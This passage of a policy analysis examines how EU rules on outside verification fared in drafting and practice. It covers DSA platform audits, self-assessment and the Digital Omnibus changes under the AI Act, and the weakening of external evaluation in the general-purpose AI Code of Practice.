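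Parliament's public health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026. The committee kept most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband called the vote a missed opportunity for patient safety. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final text, which the UK government expects in the second quarter of 2027.

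## Digital Services Act: yearly platform audits, 2020–2022

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, shows that an outside audit requirement can survive drafting. In December 2020 the Commission proposed a yearly independent audit of the largest platforms, and the final law of October 2022 requires one on stricter terms. Companies have since published two full rounds of audit reports, which show how well the audit works in practice.

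### What Article 37 requires

The audit duty applies to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. Under Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks compliance with every duty in the law's third chapter, such as handling users' complaints and assessing "systemic risks" to children, elections and fundamental rights. The audit also covers any codes of conduct the company has joined.

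The company chooses its auditor. In its detailed audit rules of October 2023, the European Commission defines an auditing organisation as one that the company has contracted to carry out the audit.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). The company then has a month to write a report on how it will respond. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply. A negative audit does not automatically lead to a fine, but the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide turnover if its own investigation finds a violation.

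### From the proposal to the final law

The table compares the Commission's proposal with the final law, which appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022).

| Feature | Proposal, 2020 | Final law, 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | Very large platforms | Very large platforms and search engines | Strengthened |
| Auditor's independence | A general requirement of independence, expertise and professional ethics | Also no related consulting for 12 months before or after, a ten-year limit, and no fee that depends on the result | Strengthened |
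| Auditor's access | In the preamble only | A binding duty to open data and premises to the auditor | Strengthened |
| Rules for auditors | Voluntary industry standards | The Commission may also adopt binding rules | Strengthened |
| Risk assessment | Once a year | Also before the launch of features likely to have a critical impact | Strengthened |
| Researchers' access to data | Researchers at academic institutions | Also researchers at other non-profit research organisations | Strengthened |
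| Publication of reports | About two months after the audit report | Up to three months after it | Kept, with a later deadline |

Neither Parliament nor the Council tried to remove the audit. The Council agreed its position on 25 November 2021, according to JD Supra, and extended the strictest duties to search engines. Parliament adopted its version on 20 January 2022 by 530 votes to 78, with 80 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs adopt Christel Schaldemose's report on 'DSA' proposal*. Parliament's own summary listed the independent audit among its measures against disinformation.

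Campaigners got some of the changes they wanted. The Counter Extremism Project (2021) asked legislators to separate auditing from consulting, because an auditor might give a client a good audit to protect a consulting contract. The final law bars auditors only from consulting on the matters under audit, so an accounting firm can still sell the same platform unrelated services. The group also wanted the Commission to take a larger role in defining audit standards, and legislators gave the Commission the power to do so. Others may have wanted the same changes.

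Companies kept some protection for trade secrets. They may remove confidential information from the published reports, although the authorities receive the full versions. They may also ask a regulator to change a researcher's data request if it would expose trade secrets. Both exceptions were already in the Commission's proposal, so any lobbying that produced them happened before the proposal was published. The final preamble limits the second exception by stating that commercial interests should not lead a company to refuse data that the research needs.

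### How much the companies had to lose

The audit may have survived without Google, Meta and Amazon fighting it. One of the most visible disputes over the DSA was about targeted advertising, which some members of Parliament wanted to ban completely. The final law bans it only when it targets minors or uses sensitive data such as religion or health.

Google and Meta earn most of their income from advertising, and a yearly audit threatens far less of their revenue, so they probably had less reason to lobby against it. If so, the DSA shows that an audit can become law when its opponents are more worried about other rules, but not that it can withstand a determined campaign. To settle the question, a researcher would need to compare what each company and its associations requested on the audit and on advertising.

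### Who the auditors are and what they found

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Deloitte did four, KPMG three and EY the other ten. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm. According to Tech Policy Press, many of the large firms already had business relationships with the platforms.

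The first audits covered 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. The results below come mainly from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| Round | Services | Overall result | Conclusions on single obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | Criticism in every report; only Wikipedia had no negative conclusion | 72% positive, 17% positive with comments, 11% negative |
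| 2025 | 23 | 19 negative, 1 positive with comments (Snapchat), 1 positive (Stripchat), 2 without an opinion (Facebook and Instagram) | 79% positive, 15% positive with comments, 6% negative |

Two more services, Temu and XNXX, had not published reports by December 2025.

Most overall opinions are negative even though most individual conclusions are positive, because one failure is enough. Suppose an auditor checks 100 obligations and each has an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion. The chance that the company avoids any negative conclusion is

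0.94¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%. In reality, failures cluster in particular companies, so more of them escape. But the overall opinion still reveals little about how serious a company's problems are, and readers need the individual conclusions.

The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% suggests that companies improved, but some of it may come from how auditors reported their findings. KPMG's three percentages add up to 100%, so they leave out cases where an auditor reached no conclusion. If auditors reach no conclusion on the most doubtful obligations, the share of negative conclusions falls without any improvement in compliance. The sample also changed because four services had their first audit in 2025. KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has an interest in showing that audits improve compliance.

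The third round was still incomplete in early December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compared their child protection measures with the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push users to less safe alternatives and threaten their privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and judged Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but had no power to make the company fix the problem.

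### Auditors without a standard

The Commission's 2023 rules require "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty. The auditor must confirm that the company complies, not just report finding no sign of a violation. Deloitte noted that the Commission kept this demanding level in the final rules. But the rules set few benchmarks for compliance, and auditors must decide for themselves which errors are serious enough to matter.

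During the consultation on the rules, large auditing firms objected to letting each auditor choose its own criteria. They argued that the results would be hard to compare and the auditors' independence could suffer. Zornetta, who analysed the first 19 reports, found that the audits also covered different periods and relied heavily on the companies' own documents. Companies often propose the benchmarks as well, which Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation compared to handing auditors an "answer key" for marking the company's homework.

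Wikipedia's results show how unreliable comparisons between audits are. It was the only service with no negative conclusions in 2024, but it had the highest share of them in 2025. Its 2025 auditor gave one verdict for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that verdict for every obligation in the article, so a few negative verdicts had a large effect on the total.

The problem is worst for systemic risks, where the law's requirements are broadest. Albert found that the first auditors mostly checked whether companies had a documented process. For example, the law requires a new risk assessment before a company launches a feature likely to have a critical impact. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to conduct these assessments, but did not say whether any particular launch should have had one. An auditor can check a policy document without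 deciding how much risk is too much, so companies largely set the standard for their own risk management.

### Replacing a critical auditor

X's audits are the best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. FTI, which audited X in the first round, was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on how a company managed systemic risks. It found, for instance, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system contributed to those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, partly because the Commission was already investigating the same duties, and then hired a different auditor, BDO.

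BDO reached no conclusion on duties under investigation, following guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of auditing firms that includes BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. In the first round, auditors had withheld opinions on systemic risks for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for the same reason. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. He points out that the practice removes the second check where it is most useful.

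After X changed auditors, BDO's 2025 report contained no negative conclusion on any single obligation, though BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. The change does not prove that X bought a better result, since the law allows companies to change auditors and auditors can legitimately differ.

Even a critical auditor can be wrong. FTI concluded in 2024 that X gave researchers the legally required access to public data, although the Commission had already preliminarily found that it did not. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking several transparency duties, including the duty to give researchers this access.

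In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) call audits done under contract with the audited company "second-party" audits and warn that they can become "audit washing", which makes a company look accountable without much scrutiny. They want researchers, journalists and campaign groups to have enough data to run their own checks. This would reduce dependence on paid auditors, but outsiders without a contract usually see less of a company's internal systems, so the two approaches could complement each other.

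### The Commission's own powers

The main reply to these criticisms is that the Commission does not rely on auditors to enforce the DSA. It can demand information, inspect premises, open investigations and impose fines based on its own findings. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information by the end of 2025, which led to 15 investigations. Three of these had ended, two with binding commitments and one with the fine on X. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over unsafe, illegal and counterfeit products.

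These powers limit the harm done by an auditor who is too lenient, because the Commission can still investigate the company. But investigations take years and cover only some duties, while the audit is supposed to cover all of them every year. And as long as auditors withhold opinions on duties under investigation, opening an investigation deprives the Commission of audit findings it could use as evidence.

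Outsiders also depend on the Commission for information. When someone requested a large platform's 2023 risk assessment, the Commission refused to release it, and the European Ombudsman (2026) found maladministration in the case. Companies now have to publish their assessments, but the public still sees only redacted versions.

### Why the audit survived

The DSA's audit may have been easier to accept because legislators left the standard for later. Companies had no detailed requirements to attack in 2021 and could expect another chance to influence them. But this does not explain why the two laws ended differently, because legislators deleted the GDPR's auditor clause even though it was also vague and left the details to the Commission.

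Accounting firms also had a reason to support the audit, because it gave them a new market. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), a study of the legal rules behind these audits, argues that provisions such as Article 37 lay the foundations for an auditing industry. But the firms' documented complaints date from the 2023 consultation, after the law had passed, so their interest in the work better explains why the audit may last than why it survived the drafting.

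The explanation that best fits the contrast with the GDPR is the small number of companies affected. The GDPR's clause could have applied to any organisation that handles personal data, from banks to small online shops, while the DSA's first audits covered 19 services. Legislators could therefore require a costly audit without facing complaints from thousands of smaller firms. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because California's SB 53 also applies to only a few large developers and still lost its audit requirement.

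The audit requirement covers a growing number of companies, now including OpenAI, a leading AI developer. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). They have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these duties, including the independent audit, will apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The audit will cover OpenAI's compliance with the DSA, not the AI model itself.

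## EU AI Act: high-risk systems, 2021–2026

Unlike the DSA, the AI Act does not require yearly outside audits for high-risk systems, the products and uses of AI that legislators considered most likely to harm people's health, safety or rights. Most providers of these systems assess themselves, as the Commission proposed in its first published text. Legislators argued less about this than about which systems the rules should cover, what companies should register and when the duties should start.

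The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council agreed its position in December 2022, Parliament followed in June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal that December. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Two years later, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus amended and postponed the high-risk rules before they applied.

### Which systems need an outside certifier

The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. This AI is high-risk if the product law requires an outside check and the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself. The second is AI for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and policing.

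Under the AI Act, the conformity assessment route depends on the product. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants may carry out its own assessment. A company that sells cameras that recognise faces in a crowd needs a notified body to do the assessment, unless it follows official standards in full. For a surgical robot guided by AI, the notified body that certifies it under the Medical Devices Regulation also checks the AI Act's requirements.

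Biometric systems, such as the cameras, are the only listed uses with a route to outside certification. They include systems that identify people remotely, sort them by physical traits or infer their emotions. Parliament had wanted to ban several of these practices. According to the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (November 2023), the Council's presidency offered to list as high-risk the practices that governments refused to ban. Parliament's text had already listed emotion recognition as high-risk wherever it did not ban it. Outside certification therefore covers more kinds of system than the Commission first proposed, partly because Parliament wanted that and partly because its wider ban failed.

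Mökander and colleagues see one advantage in self-assessment because a company's own staff can examine how it develops a system, while outside auditors often lack that access. But internal auditors may collude with the colleagues they are checking, so the researchers asked for stronger safeguards. The final law weakened one safeguard by lowering the maximum fine for giving authorities misleading information from €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover in the 2021 proposal to €7.5 million or 1%.

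### What the Commission never proposed

No published version of the Act included outside certification of hiring or credit software, so lobbyists did not remove it during the legislative process. Any retreat came before the Commission published its proposal in April 2021. Its White Paper of February 2020 had suggested that notified bodies could assess high-risk AI and that testing centres could support independent audits. The proposal used notified bodies only for biometric identification and for products that already needed them.

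The Commission reasoned that providers were best placed to intervene early in development. Mökander and colleagues add that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. Both reasons are plausible, and the shortage of medical device certifiers later showed that a law can require more assessors than exist.

Lobbying may have contributed too, but this is hard to test. A leaked draft, the European Commission's *Regulation on a European Approach for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), appeared on a French law blog before official publication. It can help identify late changes, but officials may have chosen self-assessment months earlier. Stronger evidence would be an earlier internal draft with broader certification requirements, followed by a company's dated request to narrow those requirements.

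### Five versions of the rules

The table starts with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) and the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022). The outcome describes how the 2026 text compares with the first version that contained the mechanism.

| Mechanism | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Law, 2024 | Amendment, 2026 | Outcome |
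|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside certification of listed uses | Biometric identification, unless the provider follows official standards | Same | Also emotion recognition and other inferences from biometric data, where not banned | Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, with the same exception for standards | Same | Strengthened, later delayed |
| High-risk status of listed uses | Always | Unless the output is "purely accessory" to a decision | Only if the risk is significant; the authority can object to a provider's claim that it is not | Provider may declare its own system exempt | Same | Narrowed, later delayed |
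| Registration of exempted systems | Not needed, as no exemption existed | None | Notice to the authority instead | Public entry with reasons | Public entry without reasons or countries | Narrowed and delayed |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | None | None | Nearly all organisations that use high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Same, but may reuse parts of a data protection assessment | Narrowed, later delayed |
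| Serious-incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread harm or damage to critical infrastructure | Same limits; the AI Office receives reports on systems it supervises | Strengthened, later delayed |

### How a provider can exempt its own system

The exemption was the largest change to the high-risk rules between the 2021 proposal and the 2024 law. eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes its origin in the Council's test of whether a system's output is "purely accessory" to a decision or action. Under a Council working paper from that year, the Commission would have had to define the phrase within a year of the law's entry into force. A comment in the same paper supported clarifying which uses the high-risk list covered, so demand for a narrower scope also came from within the Council.

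Parliament accepted an exemption for systems that posed no significant risk, but added an outside check. A provider that wanted the exemption would have had to send its reasons to the national authority, which would have had three months to object.

The negotiators failed to agree on the question in early October 2023 and settled it on 24 October. Under the resulting Article 6(3), a provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions. The system must:

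- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review
- do preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider claiming an exemption for any other system must document its reasoning and register the exemption, but needs no approval. The final text dropped Parliament's proposed pre-sale check and partly replaced it with the public register.

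On 30 November 2022 BusinessEurope (2022), the employers' confederation, commended the way the Council classified high-risk systems, although it was still "gravely troubled" by the law's overall direction. The Council's text was already five days old by then, so the statement is evidence that employers got a classification they liked, but not that they influenced it. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, calls Article 6(3) "a huge victory for industry lobbyists" but does not identify the request or meeting that produced it. Companies also had a reasonable argument, because a list of whole areas such as recruitment includes software that only sorts files.

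### Impact assessments and incident reports

Parliament added the fundamental-rights impact assessment. Before using a high-risk system, an organisation would have to consider how the system might affect people's rights and hold a six-week consultation. In July 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), the Council's presidency was prepared to accept the duty only for public-sector users, with a voluntary consultation or none.

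By November the presidency considered some form of assessment "absolutely necessary" for a deal with Parliament. It extended the assessment to private companies that provide services of general interest, and replaced the consultation with a notice to the authority. In the final law, the assessment also covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. In its November note, the presidency linked the assessment to the negotiations over banned practices and exceptions for the police, so governments' concerns about policing may explain part of the result, separately from any business lobbying.

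The fundamental rights impact assessment survived the Digital Omnibus despite industry pressure to remove or replace it, according to EDRi. Organisations may now refer to their data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where the two overlap. EDRi accepts this where the overlap is genuine, but fears that some organisations will cite the data protection assessment and skip the rest. For example, a benefits office could have excellent data security and still use a system that wrongly refuses payments to disabled applicants.

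The final law did not adopt Parliament's 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. It set limits of 15, 10 and 2 days, with the shorter ones for the worst cases. These match the limits in the Medical Devices Regulation, which suggests that legislators borrowed a model companies already knew.

### Standards and the people who write them

The Act does not define many of its requirements precisely. For example, a provider must reduce a system's risks until the remaining risk is "judged" acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical limit. Parliament wanted providers to explain these judgements to their customers, but negotiators left that requirement out. Providers must also test their systems against predefined metrics and thresholds, but these only have to be appropriate to the system's purpose.

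Technical standards can make these requirements measurable. A standard for hiring software could specify how many applications to test and how far error rates may differ between men and women. Providers who meet a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law, so the standard largely determines what an assessor checks, whether the assessor works for the provider or a notified body.

The standards for the AI Act are being written by a joint committee of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, with experts sent by national standards bodies. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half of the members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. Many of them work for companies that will have to meet the standards, or for firms that advise such companies. Campaign groups also take part, in much smaller numbers. Industry's presence alone does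 not prove capture, because the committee needs people who know how companies build AI.

The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if it has requested a standard and the standards organisations refuse, miss the deadline or deliver something that does not meet the request. The Council added these conditions, which made the power harder to use, and the negotiators' draft of November 2023 included them. By 2025 the standards were late, so the Commission probably could have used this power, but it proposed to postpone the rules instead.

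If the rules had started in August 2026 without standards or common specifications, every provider of biometric systems would have needed an assessment by a notified body. The postponement gives the committee time to finish the standards that would let these providers assess their own systems.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. In a January opinion, the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification but asked for stronger safeguards, according to Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026), Parliament confirmed its position on 25 March, the first trilogue took place the next day, and negotiators had agreed on most of the text by 17 April.

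The remaining disputes took longer. Parliament asked for another trilogue, which the Council of the EU (2026) scheduled for 6 May, and the negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started. That start date had put pressure on both sides to settle quickly.

The speed also makes some changes hard to trace. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal alert on the deal, reports that several provisions were in no institution's negotiating position and first appeared during the trilogues.

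#### The postponement

The Commission wanted to link the start of the rules to the standards. Duties for listed uses would have begun six months after it confirmed that enough support was available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Duties for products would have begun 12 months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028. Legislators removed the link and made the two latest dates the fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty, but the rules can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready.

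The delay is 16 months for listed uses and 12 for products. Formally, it applies only to the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the duties of providers and users. In practice, it also postpones registration, certification and incident reporting, because these depend on a system being classified as high-risk.

The high-risk rules never apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explains that selling a single unit before the rules start exempts all later units of the same type and model.

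A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling that version to private employers for years without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches an identical product in January 2028 must comply from the first day. The 2024 law had a similar exemption, but the new start date gives companies another 16 months to use it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Companies that update their software often may lose the exemption sooner, depending on what regulators count as a significant change.

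#### Registration

The Commission proposed to end registration for systems that providers had exempted under Article 6(3). Providers would still have kept a written assessment, which authorities could request. But as EDRi pointed out, authorities would not necessarily have known which companies to ask.

The Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 5 March, restores the registration duty. It deletes the Commission's argument that registration was a "disproportionate compliance burden" and instead calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Parliament also restored the duty.

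Under the final law, public entries no longer include the summary of why the provider considers the system exempt or the list of countries where it is available. For a program that sorts job applications into folders, Parliament's 2023 position would have given an authority the provider's reasons and a chance to object. Under the 2024 law, anyone could have read a summary of those reasons. The public will now see who provides the program, what it is for and which of the four conditions the provider relies on. An authority that doubts the claim must request the full assessment, which a journalist has no right to do.

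#### Machinery

The 2024 law applied its high-risk requirements directly to AI in machinery, such as a system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close. The amendment moves machinery to the part of Annex I where other product laws govern AI. The Commission must now add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, human oversight, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

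If the Commission copies these rules faithfully, the loss for safety could be small. Machines already went through the certification procedure in machinery law, and they still do. EDRi is concerned that this law is not designed to deal with bias or the surveillance of workers. The protection also depends on a text the Commission has yet to write, which gives companies another opportunity to lobby.

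#### Smaller changes to verification

Several other amendments affect who can check a company or what they can check:

- AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Fewer systems in products will be high-risk as a result.
- By August 2027 the Commission must decide where requirements can be limited because a product law gives equal protection.
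- Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must request documents through the market surveillance authority. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws.
- The Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for monitoring systems after sale. It will publish guidance with a voluntary one by September 2027.
- Notified bodies that already certify products can also assess the AI in them, provided their existing approval covered certain requirements of the AI Act. They must apply for designation under the Act within 18 months, by late January 2028.

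The last change should make a shortage of certifiers less likely, since they have to apply about six months before the rules for products start. The amendment also gave the AI Office its inspection powers, so it did not weaken verification everywhere.

### Lobbying or unfinished preparations?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared articles of the wider Digital Omnibus, including its data protection part, with papers from technology companies and their associations. They found that many of the proposed changes matched the companies' requests. But governments made some of the same requests, so the matches do not show that companies caused each change.

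The evidence on the delay is stronger. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, publicly asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed a postponement four months later. EDRi says officials relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry and made too little use of the Act's advisory forum.

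Legislators instead blamed late standards and slow preparations in the member states, which they said could make starting on time much more costly. These problems were real. A company can't easily show that its software is accurate enough without an agreed way to measure accuracy, and a notified body can't certify anything until a government designates it. EDRi replies that the Commission should have provided guidance and resources instead of reopening the law. Guidance and resources would have helped, but probably not by August 2026.

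Much of the delay was therefore due to unfinished preparations, though company pressure affected its timing and length. Unfinished preparations don't explain the attempt to end registration, because a provider that has already written its assessment can enter a summary in a database without a technical standard. The Commission's stated reason was cost, and both Parliament and the Council rejected it.

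The machinery change is harder to explain by cost or readiness alone. The Council's text of 5 March did not amend the Machinery Regulation. Parliament then pressed to move some or all of the product laws out of the AI Act's direct requirements, and EDRi reports intense pressure from industry and the German government. The official reason was to avoid overlapping rules for machines, but toys and medical devices stayed under the AI Act's direct requirements even though their safety laws also overlap with it.

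## EU AI Act: general-purpose models, 2021–2026

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. It requires developers to evaluate these models but lets them use their own staff. Only a voluntary Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators, and it allows exceptions. The Commission can also test models itself.

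### Why the Act leaves the choice to developers

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, so it had no external evaluation requirement to weaken. The Council's text of December 2022 covered general-purpose systems that companies might use for a high-risk purpose, but it relied on self-assessment. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier, and how to regulate such systems became one of the main disputes of 2023.

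In June 2023 Parliament adopted rules for "foundation models", the usual term at the time. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks by appropriate methods, "such as with the involvement of independent experts". Because "such as" made outside experts only an example, a developer could have argued that testing by its own staff was also appropriate.

During the trilogues that autumn, negotiators discussed stricter checks for the most capable models. Vetted outside testers would have tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, and independent auditors would have checked compliance. In November the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risks came from how AI was used and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first.

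The December 2023 deal fell between these positions. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attacks. Recital 114 in the preamble mentions internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate". The deal thus made outside testing optional and dropped the auditors.

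Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl, says most of the binding duties on these models were "severely watered down" in the final talks. That description is fair for outside testing, but the Act still contains binding duties that the three governments had opposed and that the 2021 proposal lacked.

The governments' paper is the best-documented cause of this result, and industry probably influenced the paper. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the leading French and German developers, were lobbying against rules for models at the time, and Mistral's adviser Cédric O had been France's digital minister until 2022. In an earlier study, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The count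 shows unequal access to the Commission, but it excludes the national ministries, where opposition to binding rules was strongest.

### A code that companies can refuse

The Act left the details of these duties to a Code of Practice. The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups, and they wrote the code with comments from about 1,000 participants. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text followed on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

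Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although signing is not conclusive proof. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that those that refuse must show compliance another way. The option to refuse gave large developers a kind of leverage that they lack over an ordinary law. One campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if they didn't sign it.

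The table follows six features through the drafts. The outcome compares the final text with the first draft.

| Feature | First draft, November 2024 | Second and third drafts | Final text, July 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | December: only for added risks, or if the developer lacks expertise. March: required, with an exception for "similarly safe" models | Required, unless the model is similarly safe or the developer finds no evaluator | Narrowed |
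| Evaluators' access | Enough time, model access and computing power | Includes access to the model's internal workings | "Adequate" access, for example to internal workings and to versions with the fewest safeguards | Strengthened |
| Safety report to the AI Office | Before the decision to release, and identical to the internal version | When the model goes on the market | When the model goes on the market, in most cases | Narrowed |
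| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | December: the same | Fixed limits, such as 2 days for critical infrastructure | Strengthened |
| Publication | Safety framework and model reports, with redactions | December: redacted model reports | Summaries where they help to reduce risk; none for similarly safe models | Narrowed |
| Risks that every developer must assess | Six | December: five. March: four | Four | Narrowed |

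### Outside evaluation in the three drafts

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) wanted the AI Office or suitable outsiders to test each model before release. They already doubted whether enough evaluators existed and asked how the Code could allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* narrowed the commitment. A developer needed outside assessors for a particular risk only if it could not show that the model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if its own staff lacked the necessary expertise. If the developer searched in good faith and found no assessor, it could assess the risk itself and explain why.

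The drafters publicly presented the new conditions as an answer to two groups. Developers had objected that few qualified assessors existed and that the commitment could lead to "a de facto pre-approval regime", while other participants had called for mandatory testing. The conditions clearly favoured the developers. The other participants got standards for assessors' skill and independence, and a promise that developers would not retaliate against assessors.

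Readers disagreed about whether the third draft was stricter than the second. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) thought it had weakened outside evaluation, because companies could avoid it by citing their internal expertise or a "similarly safe" model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, said the safeguards as a whole had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. In April 2025, Microsoft was still asking the drafters to encourage outside assessment rather than require it, which supports the institute's reading on this point.

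According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the final text requires independent external evaluators to assess a model unless the developer has shown it to be comparably safe or cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. In-house expertise does not exempt a developer, even one with a large safety team.

### How a developer can avoid an outside evaluation

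The exception for similarly safe models can cover much of a company's range. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it may not have to repeat the full procedure for them.

This saves scarce evaluators for the most capable models, but the developer makes the first judgement about similarity. A smaller model with different final training could behave in ways that the larger one did not, and an outside evaluation might be the best way to find out.

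The other exception depends on the supply of evaluators. The European think tank interface had proposed making outside assessment the default, with an exemption only after a four-week search for an evaluator. It argued that a firm requirement would give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market. The final text adopts that default, but if several developers release models in the same month, the few qualified evaluators may all be busy and the exception will apply. Legislators postponed the medical device rules when notified bodies ran short, whereas under the Code a shortage can allow a model to be released without outside assessment.

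The second draft also mentioned a third-party audit. It would have had developers review their own safety frameworks every six months, and it suggested a positive assessment from an external auditor as one indicator of success. The third draft dropped all such indicators. The deletion attracted little attention, perhaps because the drafters had called the indicators preliminary.

### Safety reports, incidents and whistleblowers

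The first draft would have let the AI Office see a developer's safety report before the release decision. It also required the developer to submit the same report it used internally, which would have made it harder to give regulators a more reassuring version. The drafters removed both requirements in December 2024. Developers had worried that early submission implied a need for approval, so the drafters made the report due when the model goes on the market. Some respondents had warned that lawyers might restrict internal research on risks if every internal report had to go to the AI Office. This concern is reasonable, but the change makes it harder to check whether a company has told the regulator everything it knows.

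The incident-reporting rules became stricter and met little opposition. The drafters noted that respondents to the first draft were positive about the commitment and mainly wanted clearer definitions. In the final text, developers have 2 days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and 10 days to report a death. Both limits match those for high-risk systems. The first draft also covered near misses, but the second only encouraged developers to report them.

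The commitments on publication were weakened more. The first draft committed developers to publishing their safety frameworks and model reports, except for information that was dangerous or commercially sensitive. Under the final text, they need to publish only high-level summaries, and only where this helps to reduce risk. The public will therefore rarely see the full results of an outside evaluation unless the developer chooses to release them.

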